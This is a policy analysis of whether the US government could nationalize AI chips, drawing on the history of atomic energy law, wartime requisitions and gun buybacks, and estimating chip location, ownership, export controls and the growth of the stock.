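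Setting a fair price would be easier for graphics cards than for data-centre chips. Millions of people trade used cards online, so officials could copy Australia's approach and publish a list of prices from before the announcement. They would need to revise the list often, though. TweakTown reports that a memory shortage was pushing up the prices of new cards in 2026. If prices rose another 20 percent while the list stayed the same, owners of the best cards would have a good reason to keep them, and owners of broken or obsolete ones would be eager to sell.

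Administration could cost as much as buying the cards. New Zealand spent nearly NZ$600 (about US$370) on administration for each gun it dealt with, and a used graphics card is worth about the same. Checking a card is simpler than checking a gun, and a large country might do it more cheaply, but administration could still double the $14 billion estimate for American cards. The government would then have tens of millions of mixed cards that it couldn't easily put in data centres. It might destroy most of them, as Australia and New Zealand did with the guns.

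Gold coins and rifles last for generations, while a graphics card is out of date within a few years. A government that could wait would not need to buy old cards, but it would have to do something about new ones. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* gives the card's share of Steam users in November 2025 as 2.23 percent. Eight months later it was 3.62 percent. At 12 million new cards a quarter, manufacturers would replace everything the government had bought from Americans in about nine months if they sent all their output to the United States, or in about three years if they sent the share they send now.

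Public consent is probably the biggest difference. Americans gave up gold during a banking collapse and tyres during a war. The firearms laws followed massacres that shocked both countries, and owners could still buy other guns. A gamer who lost a graphics card would have to accept a weaker one or none, to prevent a harm that the card had never visibly caused. A serious disaster involving AI on home computers could change public opinion. Without one, politicians would be asking tens of millions of voters for a sacrifice that adds little to control over advanced AI.

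### Where to draw the line

The gold and tyre programmes both let people keep a fixed amount, whatever they owned, which suggests a better rule than taking certain models of card. A chip law could exempt anyone with less than, say, 20 H100e, which is about 80 RTX 5070s or 30 RTX 4090s. No household comes near that, but a company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards to avoid the law would easily exceed it and have to join the register of large owners.

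Somebody could still combine thousands of exempt cards over the internet, but officials could target the organizer more easily than the cards' owners. Pluralis Research ran a service that decided which machines could join its network, so officials would know whom to ask for a licence. The 1.2-billion-parameter run and Covenant-72B used a public blockchain to score and pay participants, which would make an order to stop harder to enforce. That difficulty seems tolerable while such networks are a thousand times smaller than the leading companies' training runs, but it will matter more if they keep growing 20-fold a year.

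Small owners would be a serious obstacle if a government insisted on the 1946 rule against any private ownership. It would have to find tens of millions of people, pay them, and accept that a large share would keep their cards. Congress would almost certainly exempt them instead, just as the Atomic Energy Commission ignored small amounts of uranium ore. The exemption would leave about 4 million H100e in American homes and offices, most of it used for games.

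## Chips abroad and chips owned by foreigners

US law takes effect most easily on US territory, but more than a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity is in other countries. American companies own much of that capacity, and foreign companies own some of the chips inside the United States, so location and ownership need to be counted separately. Neither one gives a government control by itself. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much the two counts can differ across the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one, while Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

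### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the computing capacity acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026). The US share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

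There are two ways to estimate how much of the 18 percent belongs to American companies. American companies own about 85 percent of world capacity, and only 72 percent is in the United States, so they must have at least 13 percent abroad. Alternatively, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 56 percent of the AI projects by investment value. Applying that share to the 18 percent gives about 10 percent of world capacity.

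Foreign-owned chips in the United States are the hardest part to estimate, and no public figure seems to exist. The 15 clouds ranked below CoreWeave in the United States and Europe together had less than about 4 percent of world capacity at the end of 2025. Foreign companies' American sites make up only part of that, so 3 percent is probably a generous upper limit.

| Location | Owner | Share of world capacity | H100e, late 2026 |
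|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies | 69% to 72% | About 28 million |
| Other countries | American companies | 10% to 15% | 4 to 6 million |
| United States | Foreigners | Up to 3% | Up to 1.2 million |
| China | Almost all Chinese | About 10% | About 4 million |
| Other countries | Foreigners | 3% to 8% | 1 to 3 million |

The data behind this table are poor, and customs records conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. In the SemiAnalysis newsletter *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) believe that the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If so, the 72 percent is a little too high.

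The list of 775 projects ends in the third quarter of 2024 and mixes planned sites with working ones. The operator is unknown for a quarter of the AI investment, and the list identifies operators, who may not own the chips. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat counts of Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little information is public. Nvidia reports regional sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so its figures don't show where Microsoft puts its GPUs.

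### American chips in other countries

International law gives a government two main grounds for claiming authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets it regulate what happens inside its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Ireland can therefore claim authority over an American company's chips in Dublin on the basis of territory, and the United States can do so on the basis of nationality.

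Congress could pass a law claiming title to the Dublin chips, but only Irish officials could enforce it there. Iraq made a similar claim in the United States when it confiscated the property of its dead king, Faisal II, after the 1958 revolution and sued for his money and shares in New York. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965), because the property was in New York when Iraq confiscated it and confiscation without payment went against American policy. A US law that provided for payment at market value would have a better chance in an Irish court than Iraq had in New York, but Ireland wouldn't have to accept it.

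The US government might gain control of chips abroad by taking shares in the companies that own them. Large companies usually run foreign data centres through local subsidiaries, and an American parent's shares in its Irish subsidiary are property that US law can reach. The subsidiary would still be an Irish company, though, and Ireland could regulate it or take it over. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the owner would move production and know-how to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. European governments evidently have the legal tools to act against a foreign owner, but using them can cause economic harm.

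An order to the company's managers in the United States is the option most likely to work. American law already requires companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues suggest that American operators could also keep records, check what AI companies report about their computing, and enforce rules in foreign buildings. That would give the US government some control over the chips without ownership, and host states would find it much easier to accept.

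The host country could still forbid the local subsidiary to obey the US government, as a 1996 European Union law does for certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It could also requisition the chips, and would have a strong motive if its hospitals and ministries relied on them. India and the European Union already want more data centres at home for reasons of sovereignty. If the US government took over Amazon's data centres there, Indian and European governments would have a much better argument for shutting American operators out.

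### Foreign-owned chips in the United States

Chips on US territory are subject to US law, whoever owns them. Amsterdam-based Nebius, for example, agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing from a site in New Jersey. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Officials could take these chips as easily as an American company's, but a second set of rules on payment would apply.

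The Constitution also protects foreign owners, except those from a country at war with the United States. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company was entitled to just compensation for ships the government had requisitioned during the First World War.

International law generally allows a state to expropriate a foreign investor if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. Governments have argued for decades about how much compensation is due. Secretary of State Cordell Hull set out the American position in 1938, after Mexico had taken American-owned farmland and oil companies, when he said payment must be "prompt, adequate and effective". Many newly independent states preferred "appropriate" compensation, the word the UN General Assembly adopted in 1962. The United States would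 find it awkward to argue for the weaker standard now, after pressing other countries to accept the stronger one.

Investment treaties let owners enforce the standard. The United States has such treaties with about 40 countries, and similar chapters in trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, among others. Most require compensation at fair market value and let investors take the government to international arbitration. They usually cover shares and loans as well as physical property, so foreign investors in an American data centre might have claims even if they owned no chips. The United States has no such treaty with China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Older friendship treaties with Japan, Germany and the Netherlands promise compensation, but only the governments can bring a case, at the International Court of Justice.

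These rules could raise the cost of taking chips at below-market prices. If Congress set a ceiling of $20,000 on chips with a market value of $30,000, an American court might accept the lower price, but an arbitration panel could award a foreign owner the other $10,000 on each chip. Foreign customers whose orders were taken might also recover more than American ones. In 1917 the government requisitioned ships under construction in American yards, including 15 that Norwegians had ordered. A tribunal at The Hague awarded Norway nearly $12 million in 1922, partly because it found that the government had in effect taken the contracts as well. Omnia, the American company that lost its steel contract in the same war, received no compensation.

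A government could try to avoid paying by citing the national security exceptions in many treaties, and it might partly succeed. In 2016 arbitrators found that India had to compensate Mauritian investors for only 40 percent of the radio spectrum it had taken back from a company called Devas, because it needed the rest for security.

The threat of retaliation is a more practical restraint. American companies have perhaps 4 to 6 million H100e in other countries, while foreigners have at most about 1.2 million in the United States. If governments started seizing each other's data centres, American owners would lose more. Paying all owners on the same terms would avoid most of the trouble, and seems cheap because foreigners own so little of the capacity.

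### Chips that foreigners own abroad

The United States could offer to buy a Korean company's chips in Korea, but it has no power to take them. The foreign-owned chips outside China would cost between $20 billion and $60 billion at the prices their owners paid, a small addition to the domestic bill. However, many of the owners bought them to avoid depending on Americans.

State-backed buyers plan some of the largest purchases. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or nearly 90,000 H100e per company. A month earlier Nvidia had announced that South Korea's government and several of its largest companies would install more than 260,000 GPUs, which is about 650,000 H100e if they are all Blackwells. These chips were authorized or planned, and the number now running may be much lower. Epoch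 AI warned in its newsletter in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and interrupt Gulf investment.

Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project. American companies own some of it, and public bodies own some of the rest, including JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The forecast has Europe's share reaching 8 percent in 2028 and then slipping back. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a site can get power affects a data centre's returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do, so countries that connect data centres quickly will probably attract more chips, whatever their alliances.

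China is different because its government would never agree to sell and its companies can replace some of what they can't import. Its 10 percent of world capacity is about 4 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had supplied 660,000 H100e by then, about a third of China's total.

Domestic chips are a growing part of China's supply. Epoch AI reported that over the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. One reason was that Nvidia's official sales had paused after the US restricted the H20. The domestic chips are slower, which helps explain why China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power.

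China still makes few AI chips by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. A large Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A US government that owned every chip on its territory would keep a commanding lead over China, but it would not have the monopoly it had in 1946.

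### The export rules in late 2026

The usual argument that the US doesn't need to own chips abroad is that export controls already limit who gets them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has changed those controls several times in two years. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the policy for China, replacing a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for advanced chips with case-by-case review for certain chips.

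The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap in the old controls, which applied to moving a chip but not to renting one. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally have imported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the main changes:

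- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold works out at about 760 H100s, counted across linked sites.
- Advanced chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres there if the exporter reports it.
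- Data centres that were already serving such Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, apart from a few provisions.

CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that BIS skipped the usual notice-and-comment period before the rule took effect. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

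### Whether the controls could replace ownership

The case for relying on export controls is stronger than it first appears, because the new rule still applies to a chip after it is sold. If a Thai data centre bought chips for local customers and later rented a large number to a Chinese company, that transfer could require a licence, even from someone who had no part in the original purchase. The rule also quickly affected equipment that owners already had. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, that banks have paused related loans, and that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries.

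Growth in the world's stock of AI chips also favours controls on new sales. If the stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than a tenth of it in two years. Operators who want to stay competitive must keep buying, mostly from companies that need US permission to sell. Controlling next year's chips may therefore be more useful to Washington than owning the ones already in Johor or Abu Dhabi.

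Export controls work badly on chips whose owner needs nothing else from the United States. The November rule warns existing data centres that, without a licence, they may "face future export restrictions", which is a weak threat to somebody who plans to run the same machines for five years. Guidance from May 2026 was milder still. BIS (2026) said that licence requirements covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Until further notice, however, honest data-centre operators could go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips they had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, could recall the plutonium it had lent out.

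Smugglers have also evaded export controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be about a million chips at CoreWeave's ratio of power to chips. Location checks could help regulators notice when a chip has left the country it was sold to, but they wouldn't by themselves get it back from China.

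An agreement with host governments might do more than either controls or ownership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that accept international safeguards on advanced AI could import the best chips. Inspectors would have a register of chips, records of each transfer and the right to make random checks. Host states might sign, mainly because they would keep their sovereignty and their data centres. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and the agreement would not cover China's own chips unless China joined.

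### Foreign fissionable material in 1946

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission owned fissionable material only within US jurisdiction. The Act banned all private import and export of the material, even though it allowed authorized possession. It also barred anyone subject to the law from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing fissionable material abroad. The Commission could buy foreign material, or an interest in a foreign plant, without following the usual rules on competitive bidding.

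There was almost nothing abroad for these rules to affect. Canada had the only reactor outside the United States, a research machine at Chalk River that had started in September 1945. It ran at only a few watts, far too little to make a useful amount of plutonium. Britain had sent many of its best nuclear scientists to the Manhattan Project and did not start a reactor until August 1947. Soviet physicists achieved their first chain reaction on 25 December 1946, nearly five months after Truman approved the Act, and started their first reactor for making plutonium in quantity in 1948. All three governments had laboratory samples at most. Some of the Soviet samples came from Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian programme, who had passed tiny amounts of enriched uranium and uranium-233 to a Soviet officer in 1945.

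Uranium ore was the only nuclear material that foreigners owned abroad in quantity, and the United States bought it. In 1944 the United States and Britain reached an agreement with Belgium's government in exile that gave them the first right to buy the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. The mining company kept its mine and sold its output. This is probably the best model for chips in friendly countries, although buying chips would involve many sellers and governments, while buying the Congo's ore involved one important seller and one government.

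When Congress banned Americans from producing fissile material abroad in 1946, no American company had to give up a foreign plant, because none had one. If Congress now barred American companies from running AI chips in other countries, they would have to shut down or sell 4 to 6 million H100e, along with the services that foreign hospitals, banks and governments run on them.

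## Keeping state ownership as production and civilian demand grow

If the government took every AI chip within its reach, manufacturers would keep selling new ones, and the government's share of the world's computing capacity would immediately start to fall. Congress avoided this problem in 1946 by giving the Atomic Energy Commission the plants that made fissionable material as well as the material itself. A single purchase of chips would leave the designers and factories in private hands.

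### How fast the state's share would fall

If every new AI chip stays private, the state's share of the world's stock after T years is at most 1/gᵀ, where g is the factor by which the stock grows each year. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, even a state that took every existing chip would hold only 30 percent of the stock after one year and 9 percent after two.

The real shares would be lower because US law applies to only about 70 percent of the stock, which reduces those figures to 21 and 6 percent. The state's chips would also be the oldest, so they would fail first. If a fifth of them had failed after two years, the state's share of the world's working stock would be about 7.5 percent instead of 9.

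The choice of g matters more, and 3.3 is probably too high now. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the whole stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of capacity over the latest year at 2.6-fold. Nvidia's revenue roughly implies a doubling in the ten months to October 2026, or 2.3-fold growth a year, which matches Epoch AI's older figure for Nvidia's chips since 2019.

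Growth could slow further. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown but can't rule out that it is only a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Funding may limit growth more firmly, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia sold about 5.3 million H100e in the quarter to October 2026, judging by its data-centre revenue. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped another 2 million in TPUs in the third quarter, and the other makers probably bring the total to about 8 million. If sales stopped growing, four quarters at that level would add 32 million H100e to a stock of 40 million.

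| Growth after the taking | State's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2.3-fold a year | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| Sales stay at the October 2026 level | 56% | 38% | 29% |

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023. A government that had bought all of them at the end of 2023 would have owned about 8 percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is close to the formula's 9 percent, though the true share might have been a little higher because the estimates leave out chips that AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold before 2024.

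All of these shares are based on peak 8-bit speed, but for some work, old chips' share of capacity shrinks faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A year of 4.6-fold growth would cut the state's share to 22 percent.

How much this matters depends on why the government wanted the chips. If it wanted computing for its own use, it would still have nearly all the capacity it paid for. If it wanted to stop private companies from training advanced models, the effect would last only until private buyers had replaced the capacity it had taken. That would take seven months at 3.3-fold growth, nine months at 2.6-fold, and 15 months if sales stayed flat.

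The calculation also assumes that companies would keep buying chips. A cloud company that had just lost its chips would want a promise that the government wouldn't take the next ones, but one Congress can't bind the next to keep it. Compensation at market value would reassure some buyers and their lenders. If too few were reassured, the industry would stop growing, and the state's share would stay higher than the table suggests.

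### Paying for each year's output

To keep its share, the government would also have to acquire new chips every year. It could buy them or own the companies and plants that make them.

NVIDIA reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for that quarter, 110 percent more than a year earlier. If revenue grew at the same pace for another year, the next four quarters would total about $700 billion. Roughly 78 percent of new capacity went to the United States in the first half of 2026, so the American part would be about $545 billion. That is slightly more than owners paid for all the chips now on US territory, and it covers only one manufacturer. If sales stayed flat, the American part would still cost about $335 billion a year.

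The government could rent the chips out and put the rent towards the next purchase. At the long-contract rents estimated earlier, a Blackwell chip that costs $59,000 with its server brings in about $24,500 a year after running costs. If purchases double every year, all the earlier purchases together equal the current one, so the rent on them would pay for about 40 percent of it. Congress would have to fund the rest, which would also double each year. Rent would cover the full cost of new purchases only when growth slowed.

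Allocation would cost the government much less, because private buyers would pay for new chips and keep title. Officials would decide how many chips each buyer could have, as wartime officials did with aluminium and copper. This could give the government a lot of control over who trains which models. But the state wouldn't own the new chips, so its share of the stock would fall just as in the table.

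The government could instead own production, as the Commission did. Nvidia would be the obvious company to take. It earned $65.3 billion in net income in the October quarter, so even at ten times its annualized profit it would cost about $2.6 trillion, or five times the bill for the American stock. The government would get Nvidia's designs, software and supply contracts, but not the factories that make its chips, because Nvidia doesn't own them.

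The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Advanced packaging, the step that joins the two, happens almost entirely in Taiwan. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, had limited the output of AI chips in 2025. So the plants the United States would most need to own are mostly abroad, where it can't nationalize them. Congress could nationalize TSMC's factories in Arizona, but the chips made there still need packaging before they are much use.

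A law could instead give the government ownership of chips as they enter the country. Customs officers could enforce this fairly easily, since the chips come from a handful of suppliers. Buyers could respond by putting their data centres in Canada or Malaysia, so the government would also need export controls to stop them.

### Controlling new chips instead of old ones

The same growth that makes a one-off seizure look futile would let a government gain most of the stock by controlling only new output and leaving the installed base alone. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, the government's share after T years would be 1 − 1/gᵀ. At annual growth between 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold, it would hold 57 to 70 percent after one year and 81 to 91 percent after two.

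The option of nationalizing only new chips is a strong objection to the claim that the installed base makes chips hard to nationalize. Officials wouldn't have to register old chips, pay for them, or collect graphics cards from gamers, and no hospital would lose a service on the day the law took effect. The government would also deal with far fewer companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, four of them American, because those five account for the large majority of the world's AI computing. Many of the goods that nuclear export controls cover have more makers than that.

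Old chips would also matter less to the most advanced developers than one would expect from their number. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the computing used for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. The stock of chips as a whole has grown more slowly. A company limited to its 2026 chips would probably fall behind within a year or two.

The first of three difficulties is the delay. The 40 million H100e already in use, more than 20 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, would stay private. A policy that takes two years to work would give little help to a government that feared a particular model next year.

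The policy also depends on fast growth, and private companies are paying for that growth because they expect to own the chips. If the state took title to new output, it would have to supply the money or find customers willing to pay in advance for machines they would never own. If sales stayed at the October 2026 level, the state would own 44 percent of the stock after one year and 62 percent after two, and private owners would keep a large installed base for much longer.

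The third difficulty is that the new chips have customers too. Banks, hospitals and AI companies would want them, many buyers have already placed orders, and officials would have to decide who got what. This demand would continue in 2030, when today's chips will matter little. A patient government could therefore wait two or three years for the installed base to stop being a problem, but the civilian market would grow along with the state's holdings.

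Nuclear fuel is a useful test of that second problem because civilian demand was the main thing that changed. The Commission still owned the whole stock and every large plant that made the material when private companies began to want it.

### Public fuel in private reactors

By the early 1950s companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but the 1946 Act blocked them. TIME's *The Atom* reported that the Commission would ask Congress to let private companies build and run reactors, and buy, lease or borrow fissionable material from the government. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private reactors but not the sale of fuel to their owners. It includes a finding that government title to all special nuclear material in the country was "essential to the common defense and security".

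A power company could therefore own a reactor but not the uranium inside it. The arrangement worked like this:

1. The company got a licence, and the Commission supplied enriched uranium for as long as the licence ran.
2. The company paid a charge for the use of the fuel. A company with a full commercial licence also had to pay for the uranium that its reactor consumed.
3. Any plutonium that formed in the fuel belonged to the government from the start. The government paid the company a "fair price" for producing it, based on what the plutonium was worth to the government and, if the Commission thought it equitable, on the cost of production.
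4. In a war or national emergency, the government could take the fuel back.

The third step is the closest American law has come to government ownership of a private chip factory's output. The reactor's owner made the material, title passed automatically to the government, and officials set the price. The Commission could guarantee that price for up to seven years, so that companies knew what they would be paid.

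Civilian use soon far exceeded anything Congress had dealt with in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission reported in 1956 that President Eisenhower had approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of special nuclear material that February for reactors at home and abroad. That was about seven times all the United States had made by the middle of 1946.

Even so, the industry was young and had few fuel customers. The Commission had never formally found that any type of reactor was of "practical value" for commercial purposes, so by 1964 it had licensed every power reactor as a research and development facility. Leasing lasted a decade without preventing private reactors, which is decent evidence that a state can own equipment or material that private companies depend on. But the Commission was supplying a small, subsidized industry from its own plants, and the companies had never owned the fuel.

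### Why the government gave up title

In March 1963 the Commission itself sent Congress a bill to end mandatory government ownership. Its officials and industry representatives testified in favour at hearings over the next year. President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act on 26 August 1964. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), he called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" and added that the government would keep the control it needed over the material.

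The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) gave a more practical reason in its annual report for 1964. A reactor needs a large stock of fuel, and under leasing the government had to own all of it. The Commission estimated that this could tie up $3 billion or $4 billion of public money by 1980, more than it spent on all its operations in a year. That is perhaps $35 billion to $45 billion in today's money, which is about what Nvidia now sells to data centres in four or five weeks.

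Power companies would have to finance their own fuel instead, which the Commission expected to add 0.2 to 0.4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. For Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt station planned in New Jersey, that would be $0.7 million to $1.4 million a year at 80 percent of capacity. The companies supported the change anyway. In return, they would get a new service that enriched their own uranium at the Commission's plants for a fee. The Commission expected this service and increased competition to offset the extra cost in the 1970s.

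American uranium mines and reactor makers also stood to gain. The Commission's commitments to buy uranium from the mines ran out at the end of 1970, and private fuel owners would be new customers for the ore. The Act also protected the mines by restricting the enrichment of foreign uranium for American reactors. The Commission expected the enrichment service to help American companies sell reactors abroad.

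*Public Law 88-489* (1964) replaced leasing in stages:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 26 August 1964 | Private companies could own special nuclear material under a licence |
| 1 January 1969 | The Commission could begin to enrich privately owned uranium for a fee |
| 31 December 1970 | The last day on which the Commission could lease new fuel to power companies, and the last day of its guaranteed price for their plutonium |
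| 30 June 1973 | The last day of existing leases, after which power companies had to have bought the fuel or returned it |

The nearly nine years between the first date and the last gave power companies time to raise the money, and the fuel hardly lost value in the meantime. If a government took nine years to return AI chips to private owners, the chips would be nearly worthless by the end.

The Act ended government title only where that title rested "solely" on the ownership clause, as it did for plutonium from a private reactor. The Commission kept the material it had made itself, including everything in the weapons programme, and could choose whether to sell it.

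### The controls that outlived ownership

Private owners got title to their fuel and little freedom to do as they pleased with it. The 1964 Act changed the stated purpose of the law to government control of special nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". It kept or added these rules:

- Nobody could own, possess, transfer, import or export the material without a licence.
- The Commission had to refuse a licence if it found that granting one would harm national defence or create an unreasonable risk to public health and safety.
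- Nobody could help to produce the material abroad unless the Commission or an agreement with the foreign country allowed it.
- The Commission could requisition or condemn any special nuclear material and pay just compensation.

The right of recapture preserved some of the control the government had held as owner, though it now had to pay for what it took back. Title 42 of the U.S. Code still contains this right and the licensing rules, and it bars any licensee from receiving material on terms that would let it build a bomb.

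The government also kept the enrichment plants and ran them until the 1990s. A power company could own its uranium but couldn't easily get it enriched in the United States without going through the government. Public ownership of enrichment lasted about three decades longer than mandatory public ownership of the fuel, probably because the government had already paid for the plants, whereas owning the fuel meant buying more for every new reactor.

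### Demand, money and title

The history of reactor fuel suggests that civilian demand makes state ownership hard to keep. The Commission had its own plants and few customers, yet it wanted to give up title to the fuel within ten years of the first private reactor licences, when commercial nuclear power was still mostly a forecast. By the end of 1974, American power companies had 233 reactors running, under construction or on order. Leasing fuel to all of them would have required much more public money than the Commission had feared.

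Lower military demand also helped end mandatory state ownership. In January 1964 Johnson announced cuts in the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because the armed forces needed less than planned. The Commission began to shut down four of its 14 plutonium reactors, and expected enriched uranium output to fall 40 percent below earlier plans by 1968. With more material than it needed, the government had less reason to own all of it and good reason to look for customers. If military demand had still been rising, Congress might well have kept ownership with the government for longer. AI chips differ because the armed forces and private companies both want more of them.

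The Commission and Congress also preferred private enterprise for its own sake. The annual report for 1964 describes the year as a step away from "a Government monopoly" and towards a partnership with business. A government that had just nationalized AI chips would presumably not share this preference, and might put up with the cost for longer.

In Europe, by contrast, the 1957 treaty that set up Euratom, the European atomic energy community, still gives the Community formal ownership of the civilian fissile material in its member states. But the treaty also gives companies that lawfully hold the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, so they run their reactors much as American owners do. Formal title can therefore survive a large civilian market for decades if the state gives up most of an owner's rights. An AI chip law on that model would cost little and cause little disruption,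 but the government would still need licences and inspections to control the chips.
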